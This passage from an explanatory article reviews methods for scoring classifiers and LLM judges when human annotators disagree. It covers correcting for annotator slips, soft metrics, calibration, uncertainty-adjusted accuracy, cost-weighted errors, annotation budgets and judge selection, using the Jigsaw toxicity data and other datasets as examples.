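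They then draw about ten labels per item from the corrected split and calculate any ordinary metric on them. The invented comment about the slides also split people 60/40. With the same flip probability, a model would get 65% of the credit for answering "offensive" and 35% for answering "not offensive". The correction adjusts these shares without identifying whose votes were slips.

For K possible labels, the formula becomes

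s = (q − p/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kp/(K − 1))

The method sets negative shares to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With two labels, this removes a minority share no larger than p. The method leaves the votes as they are when p is zero and gives the same result as a majority vote when p is large.

### Estimating the flip probability with few repeats

Ideally, every annotator would label every item several times. Since no project can afford that, Gordon and colleagues offer two substitutes.

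The first method pools repeated answers from similar items. For Jigsaw, the researchers sorted comments by their share of "toxic" labels into 20 strata, each five percentage points wide, and calculated one flip probability per stratum.

The second method needs no repeated answers. It predicts each annotator's label for each item using matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to predict how someone will rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. If the model predicted stable labels perfectly, it would be wrong only when the annotator slipped, so its error rate would equal the flip probability. A real model also makes other mistakes. On Jigsaw labels it had not seen, its error rate was 0.222, well above the 0.122 from repeated answers. Gordon and colleagues therefore use its error rate on the labels it was trained on, which was 0.163. This brings the two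 estimates closer, but a model's training error also depends on how closely it was fitted to the data.

On a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, the estimates were much further apart, at 0.054 from repeated answers and 0.226 from factorisation. The other three datasets in the study had no repeated answers, so factorisation was the only option.

### What happens to a perfect score

Gordon and colleagues applied the correction to a hypothetical model that always gives the majority label. This model gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark.

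For Jigsaw, they report ROC AUC, the measure used in a public competition on the data. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table shows ROC AUC for Jigsaw and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Task | Flip probability | Every raw label counts | After correction |
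|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 0.122, from repeats | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 0.163, from factorisation | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| Adult content | 0.054, from repeats | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Adult content | 0.226, from factorisation | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| Credibility of articles | 0.302, from factorisation | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10H) | 0.114, from factorisation | 90.1% | 91.1% |
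| Word senses | 0.100, from factorisation | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The correction raises scores. Counting every person's label instead of the majority's lowers the Jigsaw score from 1.0 to 0.697, and removing slips restores only 0.037 of that loss. Whichever estimate is right, the results support Gordon and colleagues' main conclusion that majority labels hide a lot of disagreement about toxicity and credibility, but very little about what a word means in a sentence.

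The exact figures are less certain. Allowing for sampling error in r, the researchers put the majority predictor's precision on Jigsaw between 0.773 and 0.781 and its recall between 0.477 and 0.496. Factorisation gives a precision of 0.806 and a recall of 0.623, so the choice of method changes the scores far more than sampling error does. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly chosen settings can inflate scores, and advise competitions to fix the settings in advance. The credibility result needs particular caution because it has the largest correction but is based on only 50 articles, each rated by 26 crowdworkers, with no repeated answers.

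Some of the factorisation estimates also look too high. Annotators were estimated to slip on 10% of the word-sense items, which would mean they matched the majority on at most 90%, but they matched it on 98.7%. For CIFAR-10H, the estimated flip probability is 11.4%, but only 9.9% of labels differ from the majority. Unless the published averages give extra weight to contested items, some of the slips attributed to annotators were errors in the factorisation.

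The researchers also tested a trained model, built to a popular design from the Jigsaw competition.

| Jigsaw test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Trained model, corrected labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Majority predictor, corrected labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The trained model's precision hardly changes, but its recall falls by about 33 percentage points. This is because about half of the corrected "toxic" labels are on comments that most people considered harmless, as the majority predictor's recall shows. Objections from small minorities add up when harmless comments are common. If a tenth of people object to each of 1,000 comments, they produce as many "toxic" labels as 100 comments that everyone finds toxic, but a platform that follows the majority will leave all 1,000 up.

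### Is the majority predictor an upper bound?

Gordon and colleagues describe the majority predictor's corrected scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. They suggest calculating these scores from a small pilot, perhaps 1,000 items, before paying for a full dataset. If too many people disagree with even this predictor's labels, a team can rewrite the task or plan for contested decisions.

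This bound holds for accuracy, because no single answer can match more people than the most popular one, but it does not hold for recall. A model that labels everything toxic has a recall of 1.0, and the trained model's recall of 0.499 exceeds the majority predictor's 0.494.

The majority predictor does not set an upper limit on ROC AUC either, which measures how well a model ranks comments. It gives only two scores, so it ranks a comment that 90% of people find toxic the same as one that 60% do. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of comments that 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of people find toxic. The majority predictor's ROC AUC is 0.75, but a model that ranks the comments by those percentages gets 0.825. A model with graded scores could therefore exceed 0.734 on Jigsaw.

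Gordon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets by dividing a model's corrected score by the majority predictor's. The result depends on the metric. For the trained model, it is 99% for ROC AUC, 101% for recall and 66% for precision. Someone who saw only the ROC AUC figure would conclude that the model had almost no room to improve, although nearly half of the labels on the comments it flagged were "not toxic".

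### Checking the correction on 577 comments

Some Jigsaw annotators labelled the same comment three or more times. Gordon and colleagues used these cases to test their method, treating each person's most common answer as their stable label. This gave 2,662 stable labels on 577 comments. To mimic an ordinary dataset, they then drew one answer at random from each person and applied the correction without using the held-out answers.

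The correction brought the majority predictor's accuracy 27.4% closer to its value on the stable labels and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer, so about two-thirds or more of the error in each score remained. The KL divergence between the estimated and actual distributions of stable labels fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

The estimated flip probability was more accurate. People departed from their most common answer 10.1% of the time, compared with estimates of 11.2% from pooled repeats and 13.6% from factorisation. The 10.1% is probably a little low, because someone who departs from their stable label in two of three answers appears to have the opposite one. If everyone had answered three times, a measured rate of 10.1% would imply a true rate of about 11.4%, close to the pooled estimate.

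The 577 comments may not be typical. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw showed some comments to as many as thousands of people because of its sampling and its efforts to improve accuracy. If the repeated comments were mostly quality checks with clear answers, people would contradict themselves less on them than on other comments. Sorting by vote share reduces this problem but can't remove it. The test also uses only two labels, so it doesn't cover the assumption about how slips are distributed among labels when there are more than two.

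### Slips towards similar labels

The correction assumes that an annotator who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels. Someone who mislabels a blurred photo of a cat in CIFAR-10H would then be as likely to choose "truck" as "dog".

Suppose 80% of people label a picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog", with a flip probability of 0.114. The method spreads the expected slips evenly over nine labels, so it subtracts only 1.3 percentage points from "dog", and the split after rescaling is 81/19. If every slip were a confusion between cats and dogs, the two-label formula would apply and the split would be 89/11. Spreading the slips evenly may be one reason why the correction adds only one point to the CIFAR-10H score despite the high flip probability.

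Labels on a scale also break this assumption. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026), one annotator labelled webcam pictures by how clearly Mount Fuji was visible. Three months later, the annotator relabelled 232 of them and changed 54% of the labels. But of the 161 pictures given one of the four visibility levels both times, 94% stayed at the same level or moved to an adjacent one. If changes were spread evenly over the other levels, between a third and two-thirds would have skipped at least one level, depending on where they started. By these figures, fewer than one in five did.

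The formula for p also fails in this case, since 1 − 2r is negative when r is above one half. With more than two labels, two slips match only if they land on the same wrong label, so with evenly spread slips the correct equation is

r = 1 − (1 − p)² − p²/(K − 1)

*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) similarly calls uniform noise a critical flaw in simulated annotation errors in computer vision. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they could drop the assumption by collecting K times as many repeated answers. A project could then estimate how often "cat" turns into "dog" separately from how often it turns into "truck".

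### One flip probability for different kinds of disagreement

Pooling assumes that comments with similar votes have similar flip probabilities, but two comments can both get 60% "toxic" votes for different reasons. On the first, 60% of people always answer "toxic" and 40% never do. On the second, each person answers "toxic" 60% of the time. The stable labels are split 60/40 on the first comment and unanimous on the second, so a model that answers "toxic" to both should score 60% on the first and 100% on the second, an average of 80%.

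If a stratum contains equal numbers of both kinds, self-disagreement is 0% on the first and 48% on the second. The average of 24% gives a flip probability of 0.14, and the correction turns both splits into 64/36. The model then gets 64% of the credit on average instead of 80%. Gordon and colleagues point out that the opposite error, erasing a real minority, requires many people to slip on the same item, which becomes less likely with more annotators. But many people may waver at once on an ambiguous item.

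Some annotators are also noisier than others, so Inoshita adapted the method to estimate each annotator's noise rate from patterns in the labels, without any repeat labelling. On GoEmotions, removing the estimated noise reduced the lowest estimate of a classifier's unavoidable error from 0.258 to 0.197. With two other statistical methods, removing noise could raise the estimate instead.

Inoshita also ran the method on simulated data with as few labels per item as GoEmotions. It ranked annotators well by how noisy they were, but overestimated the average noise rate as 0.375 when the true value was 0.212. The estimate became accurate only with about 15 labels per item. With three or four, the method can't reliably separate noise from chance variation in a small sample, and risks removing real disagreement.

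*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) goes further and estimates how often each annotator gives each label at each true level of quality. This captures whether an annotator is consistently strict or lenient. An answer earns partial credit equal to the probability that it is correct, given which annotators approved it. Suppose half of all answers are correct. A lenient annotator approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a strict annotator approves 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. An answer that only the lenient annotator approves earns 0.49 of a point, and one that only the strict annotator approves earns 0.67.

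Bonagiri and colleagues report that their method gives more stable rankings than majority voting when annotators differ in reliability. However, they assume that each item has one true quality level, so their method treats lasting differences of opinion as labelling errors.

The disagreement deconvolution has the opposite weakness, because it treats errors that people repeat as stable labels. Chew and colleagues trace some of these errors to a lack of expertise. A model that gives the right answer in such cases loses credit. The correction is therefore better suited to measuring opinions than to checking facts or applying a written policy.

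### Answers an annotator would also accept

An annotator's stable label leaves out any second choice. Ana and Ben both chose "offensive" for the comment about the slides, but gave "not offensive" as a second choice. If "offensive" is their stable label, a model that answers "not offensive" gets no credit from either of them, although both would accept its answer. Gordon and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future versions weight errors differently.

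Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, replace the stable label with a stable response set, which contains every answer that a person would consistently endorse. In their model, a person may first make a mistake about which answers are reasonable, and must then pick one of the answers they endorsed. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice labels can't reveal the response sets when more than one answer can be reasonable, even if nobody makes mistakes. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, because someone who accepts two answers may pick the same one every time. The project has to ask annotators for every answer they find acceptable.

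They tested how much this matters by having five language models, now long superseded, judge the toxicity of the comments that Jigsaw had labelled. The data don't show how many people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several values. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of people would accept that label, and measured how often each model made the same decision.

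| People who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 20% | 68% | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 30% | 55% | 84% (Mistral Small) |
| 40% | 42% | 100% (Mistral Small) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority label throughout, so an ordinary benchmark would have selected it. The ranking changes because, when more answers are accepted, fewer people have to choose "toxic" for a comment to count as toxic. At 40%, it is enough for a sixth of people to choose "toxic" themselves, which favours a model that flags comments readily. These percentages are assumptions, so the table shows how sensitive the choice of model is to them, not which model was better.

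In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues also compared the effects of slips and of forcing people to choose one answer. Even with an error rate of 30%, slips usually had less influence than forced choice on which judge came out best. They had a larger effect on estimates of how much content is toxic, especially when people tended to slip in the same direction. The simulated judges made no slips themselves, so noise in the human labels affected all their scores in much the same way, which helps explain the first result.

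## Scoring models against a distribution of labels

Correcting for annotators' slips changes which labels count, but the score still depends only on the model's answer, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it. Soft metrics compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label.

### One comment, three models

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment offensive and 40% would not. Model A gives "offensive" a probability of 99%, model B 60% and model C 40%. In the formulas below, pⱼ is the share of people who choose label j, and qⱼ is the model's probability for that label.

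| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | | yes | yes | no |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | −Σ pⱼ log qⱼ | 1.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ) | 1.18 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | (p − q)² for "offensive" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | Σ min(pⱼ, qⱼ) | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 |

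Cross-entropy is high when a model gives a low probability to an answer that many people choose. Some of it is unavoidable because people's answers vary (0.67 on this comment). Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts the unavoidable part, so a perfect match scores zero. That part is the same for every model, so both scores rank models in the same order on the same items.

For a Brier score with more than two labels, evaluators usually add up the squared gaps between the model's and the annotators' distributions. Soft accuracy is the overlap between the two distributions. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, credit soft accuracy to a 2025 study by Kurniawan and colleagues.

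Accuracy puts model A ahead of model C, while all four soft metrics put C ahead of A. Accuracy measures whether most people would choose the same label as the model. If a platform has to remove the comment or leave it up, 60% of people will agree with A's answer and 40% with C's. Cross-entropy, KL divergence and the Brier score measure how well the model predicts the next person's label. Soft accuracy measures how much the model's probabilities overlap with the distribution of people's labels. A platform that wants to know what share of people would find the comment harmless gets an estimate of 60% from C and 1% from A, when the true figure is 40%.

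The soft metrics also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence. If model A lowered its probability for "not offensive" from 1% to 0.1%, its KL divergence would rise from 1.18 to 2.09, but its Brier score would barely change, from 0.15 to 0.16. At a probability of zero, KL divergence is infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but their choice of minimum then affects the result, and a few overconfident answers may still dominate the average. Model A scores worse than C only because its prediction is so extreme. If it gave "offensive" 80%, the two would tie on the Brier score and soft accuracy.

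### When the split comes from a few votes

The table assumes that the 60/40 split is known, but most datasets have only a few votes per item. With one vote per item, the average soft accuracy over many comments like this one would be 0.60 for model A, 0.52 for model B and 0.48 for model C. Model A, which is overconfident, would score higher than model B, which reproduces the split exactly. With five votes per item, the averages would be 0.61, 0.83 and 0.76, and the order would be correct again.

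Cross-entropy and the Brier score don't have this problem. They are proper scoring rules, like the payments that encourage annotators to report their true confidence, so the model with the true probabilities does best on average even with one vote per item. But chance variation in a small sample of votes still raises every model's expected Brier score. With five votes on a 60/40 item, it adds about 0.05, which is more than the gap between models B and C. Evaluators can compare models on one dataset, but they shouldn't compare Brier scores between a dataset with three annotators per item and one with fifty.

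The vote shares include annotators' mistakes, so a model can also score well by copying those mistakes. To avoid this, evaluators can first apply Gordon and colleagues' correction.

### Calibration to the majority or to people

Expected calibration error is a poor test of whether a model's confidence reflects annotator disagreement, because a model that reproduces the annotators' split scores badly on it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* with an imagined oracle that gives each label the share of people who chose it. Like the model that gave 60% to ten comments with a 60/40 split, the oracle always picks the majority label, but its confidence is below 1 when people disagree. Because the majority label counts as correct, the oracle's calibration error is the average share of people who did not choose that label. It could reduce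 this error only by giving probabilities that differ from the annotators' split.

They tested this on about 1,500 sentence pairs for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal had collected 100 labels each. The oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, which means that the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had a lower error of 0.14, although it predicted the majority label only 74% of the time.

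Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with people's votes on each item instead, in three ways:

| Measure | What it compares | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy error | how undecided the model and people are | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | share of items with all labels in the same order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Distribution error | total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
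| Expected calibration error | confidence and accuracy on majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the labels. A model can have the right entropy even when its labels are wrong, as model C does on the 60/40 comment, so the entropy error should be used with one of the other measures.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. This makes the model more or less confident on all items without changing the order of the labels, so it can't raise confidence on clear items while lowering it on contested ones. Here it removed most of the expected calibration error but little of the distribution error. It reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of items on which RoBERTa had matched people almost perfectly.

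To see how much models could still improve, the researchers drew samples of 20 from the 100 votes for each item and scored them as if they were model predictions. Two such samples had almost identical spreads of errors, and RoBERTa's errors were much larger, with or without scaling. The comparison slightly favours the samples, because their 20 votes are among the 100 they are scored against.

Expected calibration error is still useful if a user wants to know how likely the model's answer is to match the majority. By that measure, the oracle is underconfident on a 60/40 comment, because its answer certainly matches the majority. Scoring confidence against individual votes instead would make the oracle well calibrated, but it would not identify models that ignore the differences between items. Suppose 90% of people find each comment in one half of the dataset offensive, and 30% find each comment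 in the other half offensive. A model that gives 60% to every comment is calibrated to individual votes, since 60% of all votes are "offensive", but it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Detecting such models is the main reason to compare the model with people on each item.

Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs many labels per item and that it is hard to separate real disagreement from noise, such as careless answers. They also say that one advantage of the distribution error is that it is a proper scoring rule. When the true split is known, no model can score better than one that matches it. This no longer holds when there are very few votes, as the one-vote example shows, but the effect is small with 100 votes per item.

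### Several plausible truths for a skin condition

Medical experts often give several possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions that dermatologists had each diagnosed in this way. The usual method for combining such rankings is inverse rank normalisation, which gives a doctor's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, then rescales the weights to add to 1.

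In an invented example, three doctors give two diagnoses each:

| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: eczema, then psoriasis | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Doctor 2: psoriasis, then eczema | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor 3: eczema, then ringworm | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Combined share | 56% | 33% | 11% |

Earlier evaluations then treated the top diagnosis, eczema, as the truth and measured top-k accuracy, which is how often the truth is among the model's k most likely answers. But a different group of doctors might have ranked psoriasis first.

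Stutz and colleagues replace the single set of shares with many plausible ones. They use a statistical model of how doctors produce their lists to draw sets of shares that could have led to the observed lists. For each draw, they take the top diagnosis as the truth and check whether the answers from the model being scored include it. The average over all draws is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy. If eczema comes top in 80% of the draws and psoriasis in 20%, a model that answers only "eczema" scores 0.8 instead of 1. A model that lists both in its top two answers scores 1.

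The method is easier to calculate with ordinary votes. The invented comment about the slides got three votes for "offensive" and two against. If every split was equally plausible before the vote, there is a 66% chance that most people would find the comment offensive. A model therefore scores 0.66 for answering "offensive" and 0.34 for "not offensive". If the vote were 30 to 20, the chance that most people would find it offensive would be about 92%.

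The result also depends on how much the evaluator trusts the annotators. If each of the five votes counts as two, the 66% becomes 73%. The researchers found reliability hard to estimate, so they recommend calculating the score for a range of reliability values. On the skin images, they report that the usual method severely overstated the model's accuracy. Changing the assumed reliability could shift the adjusted scores by several percentage points, enough to affect which model looks best.

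A related problem arises when a model returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the correct answer at a target rate. In *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and several of the same researchers show that the sets can fall short of this target if the method relies on a single combined diagnosis per image. A set can include the combined diagnosis and still leave out diagnoses that many of the experts gave.

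Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy doesn't measure how well a model reproduces disagreement, because each draw still has one correct answer. The draws differ only because there are too few annotators to establish which label is most popular. If 600 out of 1,000 people called a comment offensive, "offensive" would be the correct answer in nearly every draw, and the score would be almost the same as ordinary accuracy. KL divergence would still penalise a model for giving "offensive" a probability of 99%, because only 60% of people chose that label.

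Even a large group of annotators leaves doubt about a few items. Stutz and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes for each of 10,000 everyday images. On 178 images, the top label was the same in fewer than 99% of draws. These make up less than 2% of the dataset, but they point out that new models had often improved on the previous best accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

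The calculation treats annotators as independent and equally reliable. If three doctors trained at the same hospital share a misconception, their agreement will make the diagnosis look more certain than it is.

### Does a good match mean good decisions?

Kang and Mussmann object that soft metrics measure how closely a model's probabilities match the distribution of people's labels, when many systems have to make a decision. A moderation system, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. They also object to ordinary accuracy, because it counts a wrong decision equally whether people split six to four on the comment or all found it toxic.

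Their alternative gives each item a cost. With two labels, the cost of a wrong answer is the size of

Δ = log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

and the sign of Δ gives the correct answer. A six-to-four vote has a cost of log(7/5) = 0.34 and a ten-to-nil vote has a cost of log(11) = 2.40, so a mistake on the unanimous comment counts about seven times as much. The normalised excess cost is

NEC = (total cost of the items the model gets wrong) / (total cost of all items)

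If annotators are unanimous on nine comments and split six to four on a tenth, a model that gets one comment wrong has an error rate of 10% whichever comment it is. Its NEC is 1.5% if that comment is the contested one and 10.9% if it is one of the unanimous ones.

The penalty for misclassifying an item can also be the majority's margin among its annotators, such as two votes for a six-to-four split. The total penalty is then how many more of the annotators' labels the model fails to match than a model that always follows the majority. For tasks where one person labels each item, Kang and Mussmann suggest using that person's confidence rating. For labels based on a measurement, such as high blood pressure, they use the measurement's distance from the threshold.

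| Task | Source of costs | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in barn images | votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | distance from threshold | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings | 11.7% | 10.4% |

On Jigsaw, most errors were on comments that people also disagreed about. The costs changed the size of the scores much more than the order of the models. Across the datasets, NEC had a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98 with error rate and about 0.90 with the Brier score.

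A model can make fewer errors without lowering their total cost. On Jigsaw, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa made about 11% fewer errors than a much simpler model based on word counts (an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 5.3%), but both had an NEC of 1.8%. A platform whose users care mainly about clear cases would gain little by switching from the simpler model to RoBERTa.

NEC can make a poor model look good when one label is rare. Toxic comments on Jigsaw are uncommon and tend to divide annotators, so missing them adds little to a model's NEC. In one of Kang and Mussmann's training experiments, the model gave nearly every comment the same label and had an NEC of 97%. Reversing its answers would produce a model that almost never flagged a comment and had an NEC of about 3%. That score would be nearly as good as those of the models that work, and better than the 3.3% of a version of RoBERTa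 without fine-tuning. Evaluators should also report recall for the rare label.

Treating disagreement as a sign that an error is unimportant can also be misleading. If a comment insults a small group and only annotators from that group recognise the insult, the vote will be split and a wrong decision will seem minor. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge this risk and recommend using a diverse pool of annotators and checking whether low agreement is more common on items that concern particular groups. Where the consequences of an error are known, such as legal liability, evaluators can use them instead of votes.

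Model confidence seems to be a poor substitute for human votes when setting costs. On 500 Jigsaw comments, costs based on a language model's confidence had a correlation of only 0.09 with costs based on human votes. On 300 turkey images, the correlation was 0.25.

On the 60/40 comment, models A and B incur no penalty and model C incurs a small one. NEC does not distinguish A's 99% from B's 60%, which is reasonable if the platform acts only on the top label. But many platforms could also use the probabilities, for example to send every comment between 30% and 70% to a human moderator. The platform would then send this comment for review if it used model B but not if it used model A, so the quality of the probabilities would affect its decisions. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that must decide every case without human review.

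### More items or more annotators?

A project with money for 1,000 labels could have one person label each of 1,000 comments or 20 people label each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to find which choice makes it easier to tell a better model from a worse one.

For each simulated item, the researchers drew a distribution of labels similar to those in a real dataset. The annotators' and the better model's answers came from this distribution, while the worse model's came from a mixture of it and random noise, with 30% noise in the main results. The researchers scored both models against the annotators, repeated this 1,000 times, and calculated how often two equally good models would produce a lead of that size. They then looked for the smallest number of labels that brought this probability down to 5%.

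The table shows that number for each dataset, with the labels per item that worked best at that budget in brackets.

| Dataset | Accuracy on majority labels | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
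| Job tweets, change of job | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two labels on as many items as possible usually worked best for accuracy, while many more labels per item worked best for total variation, which compares the full distributions. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five annotators per item are often too few, that projects often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough.

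The reason for the difference is clearer when the budget is fixed. The researchers also reported how often the better model scored higher with 2,500 labels, using the toxic-comment distribution and 20% noise.

| Labels per item | Items | Ahead on accuracy | Ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
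| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

With one label per item, accuracy and total variation are equivalent. As the number of labels per item grows, the noisier model's most common answer becomes more likely to match the majority, so its accuracy approaches the other model's. Accuracy also varies more with fewer items, and two models tested on ten items will often tie. Total variation still reflects the difference between the models' distributions, and having more labels makes the comparison on each item more precise.

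The largest numbers of labels per item are not realistic recommendations. A budget of 1,000 labels covers only eight comments at 120 labels each, and a budget of 250 covers a single tweet at 240. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same kind of fault on every item. A real model may handle insults well but miss sarcasm, and eight comments are too few to reveal that. Pandita and colleagues did not test other kinds of error or check the results with newly collected data.

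Their other results support a more moderate choice. When the aim was to estimate the difference between the models precisely, rather than to show that one exists, five to eight labels per item gave the narrowest confidence interval for total variation on four of the five datasets. With 1,000 labels, that would allow 125 to 200 items.

Other studies also reach different conclusions about how to balance the number of items against the number of ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations based on seven datasets that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with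 two ratings on half as many documents.

These findings may be compatible. In the table above, the better model's chance of scoring better on total variation falls as labels per item increase from one to five, and recovers only with many more. A comparison of one rating with two would cover only the range where adding ratings lowers that chance. The studies also measured different things, since ranking systems by their average score doesn't require an accurate distribution for each item.

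The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also treat every label as independent, although most annotators label many items. If one strict person labels 20 comments, all 20 labels reflect the same strictness and provide less information than labels from 20 different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by resampling real labels and tracking who gave them. On the toxic comments, where the same people had labelled batches of 20, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure based on the full distribution of labels.

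The newer study also weakens the advice to favour more items over more labels per item when the score is accuracy. One label per item was still best for the toxic comments, but accuracy was best with 40 labels per item on the chatbot conversations (budget of 5,000) and 100 per item on the offensiveness dataset (budget of 10,000). A project therefore can't safely take its number of annotators from another dataset. It can run a small pilot with many labels per item, record who gave each label, and resample the pilot data to see which design works best for its chosen score.

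One label per item can be enough to rank models, but a project that also reports separate scores for agreed and disputed items needs more than one, because a single label doesn't show which items people dispute.

### Choosing an automated judge

Developers now often use a language model to judge the output of other AI systems, for example to decide whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. To choose a judge, they compare several models' ratings with human ratings. The result depends on whether the human raters had to choose one answer or could mark every answer they found reasonable.

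In an invented example, half of the people who rate a reply think only "not toxic" is reasonable. The other half would accept either answer, and choose "toxic" if they have to pick one. Two judges rate the reply many times:

| | Chooses "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Judge 1 finds the same answers reasonable as people do, but always picks "not toxic" when it accepts both answers. Judge 2 never accepts both, and half of the time it rejects an answer that everyone considers reasonable. If each rater must choose one answer, judge 2 matches people perfectly and judge 1 matches them poorly. If raters can choose several answers, judge 1 ranks above judge 2.

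*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study that introduced stable response sets, tested how often this matters. It compared eight language models as judges on 11 tasks, including rating toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. All eight models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have long been superseded. Each model rated every item ten times by choosing one answer and ten times by giving all reasonable answers.

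The judges differed widely in how they handled items with more than one reasonable answer. When rating the fluency of summaries, judges who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge. Two judges with the same opinion of a summary could therefore give different ratings when they had to choose a single answer.

Guerdan and colleagues then tested how well each selection method would find the best judge for filtering, where the judge should allow or block the same outputs as people would, and for estimating how common a property is, such as the share of replies that are toxic. Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight by single-choice ratings on the toxicity task, where the earlier version had already shown that it could overtake Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the final published version, which covers nine models, they report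 that the usual approach can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

Single-choice ratings caused problems even when the researchers assumed that people never accepted more than one answer. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common soft metric, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. The judge models still accepted several answers, which their single choices did not fully capture.

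The researchers recommend a metric that subtracts the share of the judge's ratings that accept each answer from the share of people who accept it. It then squares the differences and adds them up. In the example, judge 1 scores 0 and judge 2 scores 0.25. The shares of people can add up to more than 100%, unlike the shares in an ordinary soft label, because one person can accept several answers.

This metric selected better judges than any metric based on single choices. When only single-choice ratings were available, KL divergence with the human shares first, as defined above, was often the best option. Swapping the human and model shares gave worse results. With the human shares first, KL divergence did nearly as well as the recommended metric as long as fewer than about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

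As in the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people would also have accepted another answer. They used the same value for every item in a task, although people probably accept a second answer more often on ambiguous items than on clear ones. The results therefore don't show how often the best judge would change with ratings from real people.

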